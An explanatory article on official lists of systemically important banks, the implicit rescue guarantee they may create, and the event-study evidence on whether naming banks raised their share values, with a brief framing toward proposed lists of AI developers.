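# Official lists of systemically important AI models and developers, and the implicit guarantee they may create

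## What a list of systemically important firms does, and what an implicit guarantee is

A list of systemically important firms is a public register of companies whose failure, in a regulator's judgement, would seriously damage the wider economy. The best-known example is the list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, published every year since 2011 by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The list usually includes about thirty banks. They must hold more capital than other banks, and supervisors watch them more closely.

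When a regulator adds a bank to such a list, the bank's lenders learn that it will operate under stricter rules, which ought to make it less likely to fail. They also learn that the authorities think its failure would be a disaster, and may conclude that the authorities would never let it happen. If enough investors reason this way, the bank can borrow more cheaply and has less reason to be careful, so the list partly defeats the purpose of the rules. Legislators have begun to consider similar lists for AI models and their developers, but most of the evidence on the effects of listing comes from banking.

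### Too big to fail, with a worked example

"Too big to fail" is the belief that a government will rescue a firm because its failure would harm too many others. A failure can do such harm for reasons other than the firm's size. *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) gives the example of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that was not among the very largest financial firms but had dealings with so many others that its bankruptcy in 2008 threatened them too. In the same crisis, the US government helped keep the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG from failing, and offered Citigroup and Bank of America guarantees on some of their assets, although it had no stated policy beforehand of doing any of this.

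An implicit guarantee is an expected rescue of this kind that no law promises but that investors, customers or the firm itself count on. It has a monetary value. For example, a bank might have assets of 100 billion euros, funded by 5 billion from shareholders and 95 billion of borrowing. Each year it has a 2% chance of getting into distress, in which case its lenders would lose 40% of their money. Lenders who expect no rescue need about 0.8 percentage points of extra interest to break even (2% of 40%). If they believe the government would repay them in full in three out of four such cases, their expected loss drops to 0.2%, and the bank saves 0.6 percentage points of interest, or 570 million euros a year.

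CORE Econ's *Too big to fail*, a teaching text, gives the general formula. The funding cost advantage of a bank is the gap between what it pays to borrow and what it would pay if nobody expected a rescue, and the size of that gap is

$$P(\text{distress}) \times P(\text{rescue} \mid \text{distress}) \times (\text{loss without rescue} - \text{loss with rescue}).$$

For the bank above, this is 0.02 × 0.75 × (0.40 − 0) = 0.006. Real cases are much harder to estimate because nobody can observe what a bank would pay if there were no rescues. CORE Econ reports 106 estimates from 19 studies, ranging from around zero to 3.5 percentage points.

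Cheap borrowing based on an expected rescue transfers money from taxpayers to banks, and it also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose the bank's managers could switch to riskier loans that bring in 500 million euros more a year but double the chance of distress to 4%. The shareholders would face an extra 2% chance of losing their 5 billion euros, an expected cost of 100 million a year. Lenders who expect no rescue would also raise their interest rate by another 0.8 percentage points, which would cost the bank 760 million a year. The switch would then cost 860 million and earn 500 million, so sensible managers would turn it down. If lenders expect a rescue three times out of four, they ask for only 190 million more. The switch then costs 290 million and becomes profitable for the bank, while taxpayers take on an expected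 loss of 570 million a year.

This simplified case assumes that lenders price risk exactly and that a rescue saves them but not the shareholders. If the government puts in capital on terms that spare the shareholders too, the temptation grows. Lenders who feel protected may also stop checking what the bank is doing, so its borrowing costs hardly respond to risk. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) adds that such a bank has reason to grow and to fund itself with debt instead of shares, because its creditors do not bear the full loss if it fails.

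The G-SIB list was part of the remedy for implicit guarantees. The international rule text, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*, opens with the problem of these guarantees and warns that they "may amplify risk-taking, reduce market discipline and create competitive distortions".

### How a bank gets onto the list

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, devised a scoring method meant to measure how much harm a bank's failure would do to the global financial system. The Committee deliberately left out how likely the failure is, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with identical balance sheets would get the same score.

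The method uses thirteen indicators in five categories, each of which counts for a fifth of the total.

| Category | What the indicators count |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (loans, investments and other commitments) |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims on, and debts to, parties outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, securities issued |
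| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients, payments handled, share and bond issues underwritten, trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets with no observable market price, securities held for trading or sale |

For each indicator, supervisors calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. At the end of 2024 the sample's exposures totaled about 112 trillion euros, so a bank with 3.37 trillion had 3% of the total and a size score of 300. Size is one of five categories, so this added 60 points to the bank's overall score. The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 points because it found in 2013 that this category was raising the scores of banks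 dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than intended.

A bank is a G-SIB if its overall score is 130 or more, which means an average share of at least 1.3% across the categories. Scores from 130 up are divided into "buckets" 100 points wide, and the capital surcharge rises with each bucket. A capital surcharge is extra shareholder funding that a named bank must hold to absorb losses. The thresholds and surcharges below are from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports the number of banks in each bucket on the newest list, dated 25 November 2026.

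| Bucket | Score | Surcharge (% of risk-weighted assets) | Banks, November 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5 | 0 | |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5 | 1 | JP Morgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0 | 5 | BNP Paribas, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5 | 7 | Bank of China, China Construction Bank |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0 | 16 | Mitsubishi UFJ, Bank of Communications |

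The total is 29 banks, the same number as in 2025. The Committee keeps the top bucket empty to deter banks from growing into it, since a bank that did would face a full extra percentage point of capital. If that happened, the Committee would add another bucket above.

How much news the list contains depends partly on how banks are scored and which data are published. The thresholds have been fixed since the end of 2012, but each score is a share of a changing total. The sample's exposures rose from 66 trillion euros at the end of 2013 to 112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank that stayed the same size would have lost about 40% of its size score. The Basel Committee publishes the totals and each bank's indicators, partly so that banks can see how a change in their business would move their score. Investors can use the same data to calculate the scores, and can often guess the list before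 it appears.

In exceptional cases, supervisors can override the score by adding a bank that falls below the cut-off or adjusting a bank's position, if they can document their reasons. A home supervisor who wants a lower requirement for its own bank has to make a stronger case than one who wants a higher requirement. The Basel Committee then makes recommendations, and the Financial Stability Board and national authorities take the final decision. Nobody in this process may argue that a bank is unlikely to fail or that its home country has good procedures for closing it, although both affect whether taxpayers will ever have to pay. The list therefore ranks banks only by the damage their failure would cause, which is what would tempt a government to rescue them.

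### What a named bank has to do

The list has no legal force of its own because the Financial Stability Board cannot bind anyone. National authorities impose the requirements, which the Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) sets out under four headings.

The most visible effect of being listed is the capital surcharge. It is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, and is added to a basic minimum of 4.5%. The Financial Stability Board's evaluation found an average surcharge of 1.4%, which adds nearly a third to that minimum. An increase takes effect in the second January after the announcement. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge rises to 2% on the new list. The bank has until January 2028 to comply. Cuts, such as Mitsubishi UFJ's to 1%, apply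 at once unless the national authority delays them.

G-SIBs must also have enough loss-absorbing debt, meaning bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails. Bondholders know, or should know, that this can happen. Together with the bank's capital, these bonds should cover the losses and leave enough to recapitalize the business without public money. The requirement began to take effect in 2019.

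Closer supervision means the authorities expect more of the bank's risk management, its internal controls and its ability to add up its risks across the whole group. Adding up those risks can be difficult, as the average G-SIB had over a thousand subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions when the Financial Stability Board carried out its evaluation.

Finally, each G-SIB needs a resolution plan. Resolution means closing or restructuring a failing bank so that its owners and creditors bear the losses while vital services, such as deposits and payments, continue. Regulators from the main countries where the bank operates meet in a crisis management group and regularly review whether the plan would work.

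In the formula above, the surcharge and the supervision should reduce the probability of distress. The loss-absorbing debt and the resolution plan should reduce the probability of a rescue, because they give a government an alternative when a bank fails. But publishing the bank's name may raise the probability that investors assign to a rescue. The naming effect is the effect of appearing on the list, separate from that of the requirements attached to it.

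Alongside the G-SIB list, national regulators name banks that matter mainly to their own economies. In Europe these are called "other systemically important institutions", or O-SIIs. The Financial Stability Board counted 132 such domestic banks in its member jurisdictions in 2018, up from 11 in 2013. After the crisis, a council of US regulators also named the insurers AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial.

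### Share value, borrowing cost and safety

The Congressional Research Service noted that some critics thought from early on that measures of this kind would make the problem worse. The claim examined here is more moderate. It holds that the rules work, but that naming firms cancels part of the effect because investors take the list as a sign of future rescue. Its main support is a study of bank share prices by Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt. The offset is the fraction of the gain from stricter requirements that the naming effect cancels. If new rules take away a subsidy worth 10 billion euros to shareholders, and naming gives 4 billion of it back, the offset is 40%, measured in share value.

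The offset may not be 40% for anything else. People who discuss the list often treat as one three questions that can have different answers: whether naming a firm raises its value, whether it lowers the firm's borrowing cost, and whether it makes the firm less safe.

A share price reflects everything shareholders expect to gain or lose. When a bank joins the list, that includes the cost of the extra capital, the value of any guarantee, and perhaps news about how regulators see the bank. A rise in the price on the day of the announcement would suggest that shareholders see an advantage in being named, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the advantage is an expected rescue.

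Borrowing costs reflect the guarantee more directly, because a rescue usually protects lenders. But they can fall either because a bank has become safer or because its lenders think a rescue is more likely, and the interest rate alone doesn't show which happened. The bank in the example pays 0.2 percentage points for its default risk. If a surcharge cuts its yearly chance of distress from 2% to 1.5%, that charge drops to 0.15 points. It drops by the same amount if the chance of distress stays at 2% and lenders raise their estimate of the chance of a rescue from 75% to about 81%.

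The rules are meant to make banks safer, but safety is the hardest of the three to measure because large banks seldom fail. A guarantee makes a bank less safe only if its managers respond by taking more risk, which a strict supervisor or a large surcharge may prevent. Suppose the requirements cut a bank's yearly chance of distress from 2% to 1%, and the naming effect raises it back to 1.2%. The naming effect has then offset 20% of the safety gain. The bank is still much safer than it was before the list existed, though a little less safe than it would have been under the same rules without publication. Only an offset above 100% would make the bank more likely to fail than if the regulator had left it alone.

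## Why naming a firm could strengthen or weaken the expectation of rescue

Naming a bank can affect it only by changing what lenders, shareholders and managers think the government would do in a crisis, because publishing the name does not change the bank's loans, capital or debts. Economists had models of those beliefs long before the first G-SIB list, and the models can support either the argument that a list strengthens the expectation of rescue or the argument that it weakens it.

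### Why lenders doubt a promise never to rescue

A government that wants careful banks has reason to announce that it will never rescue one. Lenders who believed this would charge risky banks more, and fewer banks would get into trouble. But sooner or later a large bank fails anyway. The promise can no longer change the loans already made, and keeping it would only add to the damage. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce in advance is not the best one to carry out when the time comes.

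Gary Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, applied the idea to bank creditors in *Thoughts on Designing Credible Policies After Financial Modernization* (2000). He explained that officials facing a large failure fear the anger of those who lose money and the collapse of other banks. They know that a rescue will encourage recklessness, but that harm comes later and the benefit is immediate. They may also tell themselves that this rescue is a one-off, but creditors have no reason to agree, since the next officials to face the choice will have the same motives. *Too-Big-to-Fail Banking in Europe* (Ioannou, Iliopoulos and Wójcik, 2023) quotes Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, calling this the "not on my watch" syndrome. Stern thought that research suggesting failures spread less than people fear would not help much, because officials can't be sure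 that past failures are a guide to the next one, and wrongly refusing help looks far worse than wrongly giving it.

Legislators could forbid rescues, but Stern expected officials to find a way round any ban, for example through emergency legislation or central bank loans. In 1991 the US Congress passed a milder rule, which required the deposit insurer to close failed banks in the cheapest way unless two-thirds of its own directors, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary all agreed that doing so would endanger the economy or the financial system. Mishkin (2006), in *How Big a Problem Is Too Big to Fail?*, thought this made exceptions rare and accountable enough to limit the problem substantially. Stern and Feldman (2004), in *Too Big To Fail*, the book Mishkin was reviewing, thought the law would make little difference in the long run because officials would still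 have the same reasons to fear a bank's failure. The rescues of 2008 suggest they were right.

Time inconsistency doesn't require any single bank to be large. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models banks that choose how much short-term debt to take on. This debt lets them invest more but leaves them needing new money if a shock hits. The government can help by lowering interest rates, but this also helps borrowers whose projects aren't worth funding. Much of the cost is the same however many banks the cut saves, so the government cuts rates only when enough of them are in trouble. A bank can therefore count on help if it takes the same risk as everyone else, but will probably get none if it takes that risk alone. Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." In this model, breaking large banks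 into small ones wouldn't reduce the risk-taking.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2006), in *Too many to fail*, reach a similar result by studying how regulators close banks. Surviving banks can buy a few failed ones, but when many fail at once, the regulator's best remaining option is to rescue some or all of them. This gives banks a reason to take the same risks as each other. US regulators had already behaved much like this, for small banks as well as large ones. About 1,100 commercial banks failed between 1979 and 1989, and Mishkin quotes Stern and Feldman's figure that the authorities fully protected 99.7% of all deposit liabilities.

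Lenders already expect large banks, and to some extent all banks, to be rescued. Publishing a list can therefore raise that expectation, lower it or shift it from some banks to others. Farhi and Tirole conclude from their model that if regulation is expensive, the authorities should confine it to the institutions they would be most tempted to save. This supports a kind of list, but a supervisor could regulate those banks more strictly without publishing their names.

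### What vagueness can do, and what a list takes away

A government can refuse to say whether it would rescue a firm if it can't credibly rule out a rescue and doesn't want to guarantee one. Central bankers call this constructive ambiguity. Lenders who think the odds of a rescue are even still charge a bank half the full price for the risk of default, and have some reason to monitor the bank.

*Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity* (Freixas, 1999) compares the costs and benefits of rescues and provides a theoretical basis for keeping them unpredictable. It finds that if a central bank can commit to a policy in advance, its best policy for many banks is a mixed strategy, in which it rescues some of the banks that meet its conditions and closes others at random. If a bank's failure would do enough damage to society, the best policy is always to rescue it. A central bank that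 can't commit in advance chooses whichever option costs less at the time, and banks anticipate this and structure their borrowing to benefit from it as much as possible.

Other models give broadly similar results. Eijffinger and Nijskens, in *A Dynamic Analysis of Bank Bailouts and Constructive Ambiguity*, find that a bank unsure of rescue holds more capital and more liquid assets than the rules require, unless these are too expensive. Huang and Goodhart (1999), in *A Model of the Lender of Last Resort*, also offer a rationale for ambiguity. But in their model, a central bank that worries about failures spreading has too strong an incentive to rescue banks, and also worrying about moral hazard weakens that incentive only slightly.

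Deciding rescues by lottery takes as much commitment as refusing them all, because nobody can make a government abide by the draw once a bank is failing. *Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013) describes how uncertainty can discourage excess borrowing without any promise, because the government itself is uncertain. When a bank runs out of money, the government doesn't know whether only that bank has a problem or all banks do. If only that bank does, a healthy competitor can take it over without public money. A fairly optimistic government therefore lets the first bank fail and waits to learn more. Bankers expect this, so each tries to hold a little more cash and a little less debt than its rivals to avoid failing first. In the simplest version of the model, this competition removes all the excess borrowing, as a believable promise of no rescues would. If chance also affects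 how much cash each bank has, competition removes only part of the excess.

This works only if competitors could absorb the failing bank. When one bank is much larger than the rest, the government has to save it even if it is the first to fail, so the large bank has no reason to limit its risk. The smaller banks can then take almost as much risk, because they only need to stay slightly safer than the large one.

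A published list removes some of this useful doubt. Lenders still don't know whether a named bank would get help, but they know that the authorities have measured the damage its failure would do and found it severe. The bank now looks more like one that the central bank would always save, in Freixas's terms, or one that no competitor could absorb, in Nosal and Ordoñez's.

This may not matter much for the very largest banks, since both models imply that ambiguity never restrained them. Lenders knew that JP Morgan Chase was important without the Financial Stability Board listing it. If a list removes useful doubt about rescue, it should do so mainly for banks near the 130-point cut-off. Even there the effect may be modest, because investors can often work out the scores themselves.

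The usefulness of this doubt is also debatable. Stern accepted that ambiguity was better than an explicit guarantee, but thought the advantage would last only until the first rescue. If officials intend to let creditors lose money, he argued, keeping quiet leaves those creditors too hopeful of a rescue. Creditors can also guess wrong about what officials will do, in ways that hurt others. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Capital* gives the example of Reserve Primary, a large money market fund that bought heavily into Lehman Brothers' debt in the months before the bankruptcy, apparently because its managers misjudged what regulators would do.

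White and Walther add a reason to distrust official discretion. A regulator who chooses to impose losses on a bank's creditors may reveal that it has seen something alarming in the bank's accounts, and creditors who can still withdraw their money may run. To avoid this, a regulator with wide discretion will be too lenient. In their model, rules that require tough treatment after bad public news work better.

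### A list of banks that the authorities will make able to fail

Stern and Feldman disagreed with those who saw no realistic alternative to ambiguity and supervision. They wrote that a pledge never to bail anyone out "will certainly be breached", but that governments could still lower expectations of rescue by making a large failure less frightening. Governments could rehearse the failure of a large bank, decide in advance how the law would treat its creditors, and limit how much banks owe one another through the payment system. Stern and Feldman pointed out that many countries had established expectations of low inflation when few people thought it possible.

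The resolution plans and loss-absorbing debt that G-SIBs must now have follow the same reasoning. *The interplay between too big to fail policies and why it matters* (Ebner and Westhoff, 2023) explains why these matter more for the rescue decision than the capital surcharge does. A government will let a bank fail only if the damage would be smaller than the cost of a rescue, including the moral hazard it would create. Suppose a failure would cost the economy 60 billion euros and a rescue would cost 25 billion. Extra capital that halves the chance of failure also halves the chance of having to pay for a rescue, but if the bank does fail, the government still faces the same two costs and will step in. If a resolution plan cuts the damage from failure to 20 billion, the government can let the bank fail. Capital also reduces the damage somewhat, since losses do less harm when shareholders bear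 them, but that isn't its main purpose.

Ebner and Westhoff treat systemic importance and resolution planning as closely linked, because both concern the damage that a failure would do. On this view, authorities that name a bank acknowledge that its failure would be dangerous today and commit themselves to making it less so. An investor who trusted them would treat the list as a warning that creditors of these banks will bear losses next time. Naming would then raise the no-bailout probability, which is the chance, implied by market prices, that a failing firm's creditors will bear their losses.

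The argument depends on resolution being credible. Mark Carney, then chair of the Financial Stability Board, announced in November 2014 that new rules for the thirty or so global banks would prevent future bailouts. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever* recalls this announcement and argues that markets don't believe such promises. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, argued that resolution was still not viable for systemically important banks. He wrote that politicians had not accepted that creditors should take the losses, or that a bank's home authority should handle a whole international group through its parent company. He added that the European Union lacked enough money to keep a bank running during resolution.

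Investors can't easily check who is right. Ebner and Westhoff, in *Joining up prudential and resolution regulation for systemically important banks*, note that authorities often keep their assessments of how well a bank could go through resolution confidential, and that very few banks have actually gone through it. The list of systemically important banks, by contrast, is published every year. Investors can therefore see more easily that a bank's failure would be dangerous than that the danger has shrunk. National authorities could have shown they were serious by imposing higher surcharges on banks without a credible resolution plan, but Ebner and Westhoff reported in 2023 that none had done so.

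### Separating safety from subsidy in the price of debt

Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, give a simple pricing identity that separates what the requirements do from what naming does. They took it from work by Berndt, Duffie and Zhu on US banks and used it to test whether European G-SIBs borrow more cheaply. A bank's credit spread, the part of its borrowing cost that pays lenders for the risk of default, is

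$$s = p \times \text{LGD} \times \pi,$$

where $p$ is the yearly probability of default in the absence of public support, LGD (loss given default) is the share of their money that creditors would then lose, and $\pi$ is the no-bailout probability. The usual market measure of $s$ is the CDS spread, the yearly price of insurance against the bank's default. If $\pi$ is 1, creditors charge for the whole risk, and the lower it is, the more of the risk they expect the government to take.

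The following illustration uses invented numbers. A bank has a 2% chance of default, creditors would lose 60% if it defaulted without a bailout, and the probability of no bailout is 0.7. Its spread is 2% × 60% × 0.7, or 84 basis points. Stricter requirements then cut the chance of default to 1.5%, and the spread falls to 63 basis points. When the regulator publishes the bank's name, investors become more confident of a rescue. The probability of no bailout falls to 0.6, and the spread falls to 54 basis points. The subsidy in the table is the bank's funding cost advantage.

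| | Chance of default | No-bailout probability | Spread (basis points) | Spread without support | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 0.7 | 84 | 120 | 36 |
| With requirements | 1.5% | 0.7 | 63 | 90 | 27 |
| With requirements and naming | 1.5% | 0.6 | 54 | 90 | 36 |

The spread falls by 30 basis points in all. The first 21 come from a lower chance of default. The last 9, from 63 to 54, are pure subsidy, because the chance of default stays at 1.5% while taxpayers take over a little more of the risk. The requirements had reduced the borrowing-cost subsidy from 36 basis points to 27, and naming brings it back to 36. Naming therefore offsets all of the requirements' reduction in the subsidy but none of their improvement in safety.

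The bank becomes less safe only if its managers respond by taking more risk, and even then its spread can stay low. If riskier loans raise the chance of default to 1.6%, the spread is about 58 basis points, still lower than the 63 the bank paid before investors saw its name on the list. If the managers take enough risk to bring the chance of default back to 2%, the spread is 72 basis points, compared with 84 at the start, when the chance of default was also 2%.

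Whether managers respond like this depends on what they and the shareholders would lose if the firm failed. Mishkin notes that a rescue usually protects creditors, while managers often lose their jobs and shareholders lose much of their investment. A profitable bank also has a franchise value, the profits it can expect to earn if it stays in business, which it loses on closure even if every creditor gets paid. A capital surcharge adds to what shareholders have at stake. In 2006, Mishkin took high profits and rising capital as signs that large US banks had little reason to exploit the guarantee. Several of those banks needed help shortly afterwards, so these restraints are not always enough.

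The illustration holds the loss given default at 60%, but a real G-SIB's requirements would also change that figure. Junior bonds take losses before ordinary senior bonds, so more junior debt protects senior creditors without any help from the government. If it cut their loss to 50%, the spread in the last row would fall from 54 basis points to 45, even if the chances of default and rescue stayed the same. Deen and Dimitrov control for the amount of junior debt because this protection would otherwise look like an implicit guarantee.

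### What happens to the firms left off

If lenders know that the authorities have checked every large bank and named those whose failure would be dangerous, they may conclude that the government wouldn't rescue the others. In a second invented example, every bank again has a 2% chance of default and a 60% loss on default. Before the list exists, lenders can't tell which banks the government would rescue, so they put the chance of rescue at 50% for every bank. After publication, they put it at 80% for named banks and 20% for the rest.

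| | Expected chance of rescue | Spread (basis points) | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bank, before the list | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Named banks, after | 80% | 24 | 96 |
| Unnamed banks, after | 20% | 96 | 24 |

The named banks gain 36 basis points and the unnamed banks lose 36. Whether the total subsidy rises or falls depends on the named banks' share of all bank debt. If their share is half, the total stays the same. If it is three-quarters, lenders expect rescue for 65% of the debt instead of 50%, and the total rises by 30%. If it is a quarter, the figure drops to 35% and taxpayers are better off.

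In the same example, comparing the two groups does not measure the full guarantee. Deen and Dimitrov explain that the identity gives only the ratio of systemic banks' no-bailout probability to that of other banks. Before the list, this ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so a researcher would find no guarantee, although every bank enjoys a subsidy of 60 basis points. Afterwards it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the researcher would measure an advantage of 72 basis points for the named banks. That is less than their full subsidy of 96 basis points. It is also twice what they gained from being named, because half of the gap comes from the unnamed banks losing protection.

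A shift like this could be worthwhile because lenders would have more reason to watch unnamed banks, and most of the remaining guarantee would go to banks with extra capital and closer supervision. But it could also hurt small banks, which would pay four times as much as their named competitors for the same risk, and give them a reason to merge until they qualify for the list.

Lenders may still expect the government to rescue unnamed banks. Ioannou and colleagues found that the rating agency Moody's still assumed some government support for European banks outside the G-SIB group, though less than for G-SIBs. Leaving a bank off a list is at most a hint that the government would let it fail, and a hint is no more binding than an outright promise. Each unnamed bank may be small enough for a competitor to buy, but if many of them have made the same bad loans and fail together, there will be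 too few buyers, and the government will face the choice that Acharya and Yorulmazer describe.

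## How share prices moved when regulators named firms

If investors see a bank's listing as a sign that the government would rescue it, its shares should rise when they learn it is on the list. Economists have looked for such a rise after regulators named banks in 1984, 2011 and 2016, and insurers in 2013, and have found gains, losses and no reaction.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond what the movement of the whole market would explain. The researcher takes a stretch of ordinary trading before the event, often 200 or 250 days, and estimates how the bank's shares usually move with a market index. The abnormal return of bank $i$ on day $t$ is then

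$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (a_i + b_i R_{mt}),$$

where $R_{it}$ is the return on the bank's shares, $R_{mt}$ is the return on the index, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ describe the usual relationship between them. Suppose $a$ is zero and $b$ is 1.2. If the index rises by 0.5% on the day of an announcement, the bank should rise by 0.6%. If it rises by 2.1%, the abnormal return is 1.5%, or 750 million euros for a bank worth 50 billion. Researchers average this figure over all the named banks. They often add up several days as well, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to digest it.

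The method measures only the effect of news that investors did not expect. Suppose being named raises a bank's share value by 2%, and investors already think the bank is 90% likely to be named. The share price then reflects a gain of 1.8% before the announcement, so being named adds only 0.2%. A bank with an even chance would rise by 1% if named and fall by 1% if left off. A reaction of zero can therefore mean either that being named is worth nothing or that investors fully expected it.

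Unrelated news is also a bigger problem for lists than for most events, because a list names all its banks on the same day. Banks' shares tend to stray from what the index predicts together, since news about a government's debts affects many banks at once. If each bank's shares typically stray by 2% a day, and the correlation between any two banks is 0.3, the average for 29 banks has a typical error of about 1.1%, enough to hide an effect of 1%. If the shares strayed independently, the typical error would be less than 0.4%. Adding more banks barely reduces the error when their shares stray together.

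### The eleven banks of 1984

In May 1984 depositors ran on Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States. Almost 2,300 smaller banks had money in it. According to *History of the Eighties*, published by the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, 66 of them had placed more than their entire equity there. The authorities promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, although deposit insurance covered only up to $100,000. In July they arranged to take over $4.5 billion of the bank's bad loans and put in $1 billion of capital, but shareholders lost nearly everything.

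That September, members of Congress asked Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised nationally chartered banks, whether the government would ever let a large bank fail. Conover thought it important to find a way to do so, but admitted that "we don't have a way right now", as quoted in Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. According to Milken Institute's *The Big Keep Getting Bigger*, he was discussing the eleven largest banks but did not name them. The Wall Street Journal named them the next day, under the headline "U.S. Won't Let 11 Biggest Banks in Nation Fail".

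O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that the shares of banks deemed too big to fail gained value and those of other banks lost it. The size of these effects varied with a bank's size and solvency. Investors responded to the policy the newspaper had described, not the one Conover intended. Allen, Cyree and colleagues (2018), in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act*, point out that the gains went to all the banks on the newspaper's list, including those outside Conover's authority.

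Credit raters drew a similar conclusion. Morgan and Stiroh's *Too big to fail after all these years* found that raters raised their ratings on the eleven banks' new bonds by about a notch relative to unnamed banks' bonds.

The 1984 episode nearly isolates the effect of naming, because no capital surcharge or other new requirement came with the names. The losses at unnamed banks also fit the idea that a list shifts expected protection from some banks to others. But along with the eleven names, investors heard that the government had no way to let these banks fail, only months after it had rescued one of them. The Financial Stability Board published its list together with plans for making banks able to fail, so investors need not react to it in the same way.

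### The evidence for a partial offset

*The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) tries to separate the effect of the G-SIB rules from the effect of naming the banks they cover. It follows the shares of the 300 largest banks from 52 countries across 12 events between 2008 and 2011, some of which were announcements about the coming rules and others of which revealed which banks would be covered. News of the rules lowered the share value of the banks concerned, and official designation offset part of that loss.

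It is less certain which losses naming offset, because rules can lower a bank's share price by taking away an implicit guarantee, but also by making the bank raise expensive capital and hire compliance staff. *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective in Limiting "Too Big to Fail"?*, a summary from the Swiss Finance Institute, makes clear that the case for the rules having worked depends on the first explanation. Krettek (2023), in *Basel II.5 to Basel IV*, found that European bank shares also reacted badly to stricter general rules on market and credit risk, which named no banks. If the G-SIB rules cost shareholders 10 billion euros, of which 6 billion was lost subsidy and 4 billion was compliance, and naming gave them back 4 billion, it would offset 40% of the total loss in share value but 67% of the lost subsidy.

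To test whether the gain from designation came from an expected rescue, Moenninghoff and colleagues looked at which banks gained most. Investors already expect a government to save a bank it owns, so a place on the list should add little to that bank's value. The share prices of banks with more government ownership reacted less positively. This is the study's best evidence for the rescue explanation, but it is not conclusive because state-owned banks differ from others in many ways. Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds, for instance, had state shareholders because they had recently needed bailouts.

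Banks facing higher surcharges also gained less. SFI calls this consistent with the rescue explanation, but a higher surcharge would limit a bank's share price gain whether or not anyone expected a rescue. Investors also had to estimate the surcharges in 2011, because the authorities did not plan to assign banks to surcharge buckets until November 2012.

A third test did not support the rescue explanation. A rescue is worth more if the government can afford it, so banks from countries with good credit ratings should have gained most from being named, but the researchers found no clear relationship. The SFI summary suggests that investors may have expected Europe's joint rescue funds to step in where a national government could not. That is plausible, but the rescue explanation would not have predicted it beforehand.

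### The first official list

The Financial Stability Board published its first list of systemically important banks, which named 29, on 4 November 2011. Abreu and Gulamhussen (2013), in *The stock market reaction to the public announcement of a supranational list*, found no abnormal returns around that date. They concluded that naming the banks had not reduced moral hazard, but the same result could equally be evidence that naming them had not increased it.

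Investors had a long time to guess the names. The Financial Times published a leaked list of 24 banks on 30 November 2009, and 19 of them were later named on the official list. On 19 July 2011 the Basel Committee published its scoring method and said it expected to name 28 banks. Six days later the rating agency Moody's applied a similar method and published its own list of 28.

If the names became predictable in July, share prices should have reacted then. In *The value of being a systemically important financial institution*, Bongini, Di Battista and Nieri compared the reactions around both dates for 70 large banks, including 29 that represented the groups on the final list. The table gives their average abnormal returns. The three-day figures start on the day of the announcement, and the five-day figures start two trading days before it.

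| Banks | July, three days | July, five days | November, three days | November, five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named (29) | +5.06% | +2.93% | −0.63% | −0.55% |
| Not named (41) | +1.99% | +1.69% | −0.37% | −0.31% |
| Named, European (17) | +7.26% | +4.19% | −1.02% | −1.11% |
| Named, US (8) | +3.06% | +1.93% | +0.51% | +0.93% |
| Named, Asian (4) | −0.28% | −0.45% | −1.22% | −1.16% |

None of the November figures differs significantly from zero. In July, the banks that would later be named gained about three percentage points more than the others over three days, a statistically significant difference. Bongini and colleagues took this as a sign that investors expected these banks to receive support and therefore borrow more cheaply.

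The July gain may have other explanations. On the same day, the Basel Committee published the proposed surcharges and the Financial Stability Board published plans for closing large banks. Shareholders who had feared tougher terms might have been relieved. On 15 July, European regulators had released the results of stress tests that few large banks failed. On 21 July, the last day of the three-day window, euro-area leaders agreed on a second rescue for Greece. The gains were largest in Europe, where the stress tests and the rescue mattered most. In a later version of the study, which Bongini and Nieri published with a new co-author in 2015, only European banks showed a positive reaction, according to Allen and colleagues.

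This makes the effect of naming firms hard to isolate. The likely names and the rules were both news in July, and by November, when the rules were settled, the names were no longer much of a surprise.

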